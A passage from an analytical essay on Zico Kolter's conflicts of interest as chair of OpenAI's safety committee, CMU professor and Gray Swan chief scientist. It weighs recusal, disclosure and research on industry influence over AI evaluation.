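Kolter's hardest conflict as a professor comes from his confidential knowledge of OpenAI. Suppose one of his doctoral students finds a new way to break OpenAI's safeguards, and Kolter has learned from committee documents that OpenAI is already worried about that weakness. If he encourages the student, he may be using confidential information. If he suggests a different topic, he may be harming the student's career to protect OpenAI. Saying nothing is also awkward, since the student expects advice. The attack on chatbots that Kolter published in 2023 was this sort of work, but he didn't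 have this problem then because he knew nothing that OpenAI hadn't made public.

Another professor could take over such a project, and the university could write a rule about when that has to happen. It may have done so privately.

A student who wants to work at OpenAI might hesitate to publish something embarrassing about the company, knowing that the head of the department is on its board, even if Kolter does and says nothing to discourage it. His seat might equally reassure a student that OpenAI takes criticism from his department seriously.

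Kolter's roles also compete for his time. American universities commonly let professors spend about one day a week on outside work, or around 40 days in a nine-month academic year. If Carnegie Mellon held Kolter to a similar limit, OpenAI, Gray Swan and Bosch would have to share those days. If OpenAI wanted to launch a model in the same month that Gray Swan had a deadline, one of them would have to wait. His summers are freer, and as a department head, he may have a special arrangement. Still, the SSC has no known staff of its own, so its chair's time is one of its few resources.

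### Research on industry money

The best-known study of technology companies' money in AI departments is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla. They compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. They found that, at four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. They argued that companies use such funding to look responsible and to influence which questions researchers ask.

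The comparison with tobacco is stronger on methods than on results. Abdalla and Abdalla showed that the funding was widespread and that companies had motives for giving it, but couldn't show what the same professors would have written without it. Tobacco companies were also defending a product whose harm was well established, whereas AI companies fund some research meant to find faults in their products, including the kind Kolter does.

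Later work comes closer to measuring an effect. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of the papers they examined in leading journals had ties to industry that the researchers should have disclosed but in most cases hadn't. Papers with such ties also paid less attention to the effects of platform-wide features, which a company would find most expensive to change. Researchers who already prefer other topics may be more likely to get industry money, so the money needn't have caused the difference. But the difference fits Abdalla and Abdalla's fear that industry money would change which questions researchers ask, rather than lead them to falsify their results.

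Kolter's interests are most likely to affect the SSC by leading him to think first of the dangers his company tests for. He would notice if somebody asked him to approve an unsafe model, but he'd be much less likely to notice this bias. His research doesn't protect him against it, since he chose to study those dangers as a scientist before he sold tests for them.

### What could be done about each conflict

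| Conflict | Possible remedy | What is on public record |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' interests against the mission | A seat on the nonprofit's board only | In force, and written into the agreements with both states |
| OpenAI uses Gray Swan's platform | Kolter stays out of decisions about the contract | No announced recusal |
| The SSC reviews Gray Swan's test results | Another member leads that part of the review | No announced arrangement |
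| Gray Swan ranks OpenAI's models | State his OpenAI seat beside the results, and keep him out of the grading | A written conflict policy, but the seat is missing from the funding announcement |
| A possible stake in Gray Swan | Sell it, or publish its size | Hendrycks gave up his, and Kolter has announced nothing |
| Board secrets against open research | Another professor supervises work on OpenAI's models | Federal rules on financial interests, but no published plan |

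Outsiders can confirm only one remedy, which addresses a conflict that OpenAI's restructuring created. The other conflicts concern Kolter's own affairs, and the public has to trust that private arrangements address them. Such arrangements may well exist. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to have robust conflict-of-interest policies, as Not For Private Gain points out, and a competent company lawyer would have asked about Gray Swan before Kolter joined the board.

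OpenAI has shown that it can announce a recusal. The OpenAI Foundation announced one for Christiano's government job at the end of its notice about his appointment. It bars him from every model evaluation, not only those of OpenAI's models. A narrower recusal would not have been enough, because a government adviser who also sits on OpenAI's board could help OpenAI by being hard on a competitor's model.

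If Kolter followed the same rule at Gray Swan, he would have to stay out of its tests of every company's models, which would leave him little to do as chief scientist of a testing company. A narrower rule would be more realistic. He could stay out of the grading for public rankings and let somebody else chair the SSC when it discusses Gray Swan's contract or relies on the company's results. In his first two years, stepping aside would have left the other members with no AI researcher to turn to. Now Christiano could lead those discussions.

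OpenAI already expects something like this from outsiders, since its protocols for embedded assessors include a section on what it calls conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. It would be odd to ask more of a visiting researcher than of Kolter, who chairs the committee to which disputes can go.

Gray Swan could also disclose its sources of income, as Transluce, another testing group, does. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 income came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as donations, and that none came from the companies themselves. Transluce also promises to label any evaluation that a developer has paid for. A company with competitors can't publish everything that a charity can, but Gray Swan could state what percentage of its revenue comes from OpenAI without revealing its prices.

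Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Gray Swan might meet this standard if OpenAI is one of more than 20 customers. But neither condition covers an evaluator whose founder helps govern the company it evaluates, perhaps because this is so unusual.

Transluce's policy follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope affects Gray Swan whether or not Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, because every company that sells tests to developers wants repeat business.

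Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, all then at Carnegie Mellon, asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers were paid more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice nearly enough. Perhaps the advisers felt that they had warned their listeners, who were then responsible for judging the advice. Telling the public about Kolter's seat would still be better than not telling it, but it wouldn't be a substitute for recusal.

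### Whether anyone without ties could do the job

All this assumes OpenAI could find somebody equally good with fewer competing interests, which may be wrong. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that around 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies also built nearly all of the largest models, because they had the computing power to train them. An academic who refused all contact with those companies would have stayed independent but missed much of what the SSC has to judge.

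Even the people who watch the industry tend to come from it. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists such connections, noting that Page Hedley, who helped organise the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, was once its policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman sees the list as a sign of how closely the evaluators are tied to the companies. It could also just show that few people understood these systems early on, and that they had to work at the companies to learn about them.

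Gray Swan probably makes Kolter better at overseeing OpenAI. Its contests have produced more than a million records of people attacking AI models, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the latest version offers $300,000 in prizes. A chair who sees current attacks will ask OpenAI's staff better questions than one who reads about them in a journal a year later. Kolter can also compare OpenAI with other laboratories, which an ordinary director can't do.

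This is a good argument for letting him work at Gray Swan but a poor one for letting him own part of it, because he would learn just as much about new attacks from the work without shares. Giving them up would be a lot to ask of a founder whose company has just raised $40 million. He might prefer to leave OpenAI's board, and the SSC would then lose one of its two AI researchers. It would be much easier for him to publish the size of his stake and step aside when Gray Swan's work comes before the committee, and OpenAI could still use his knowledge the rest of the time.
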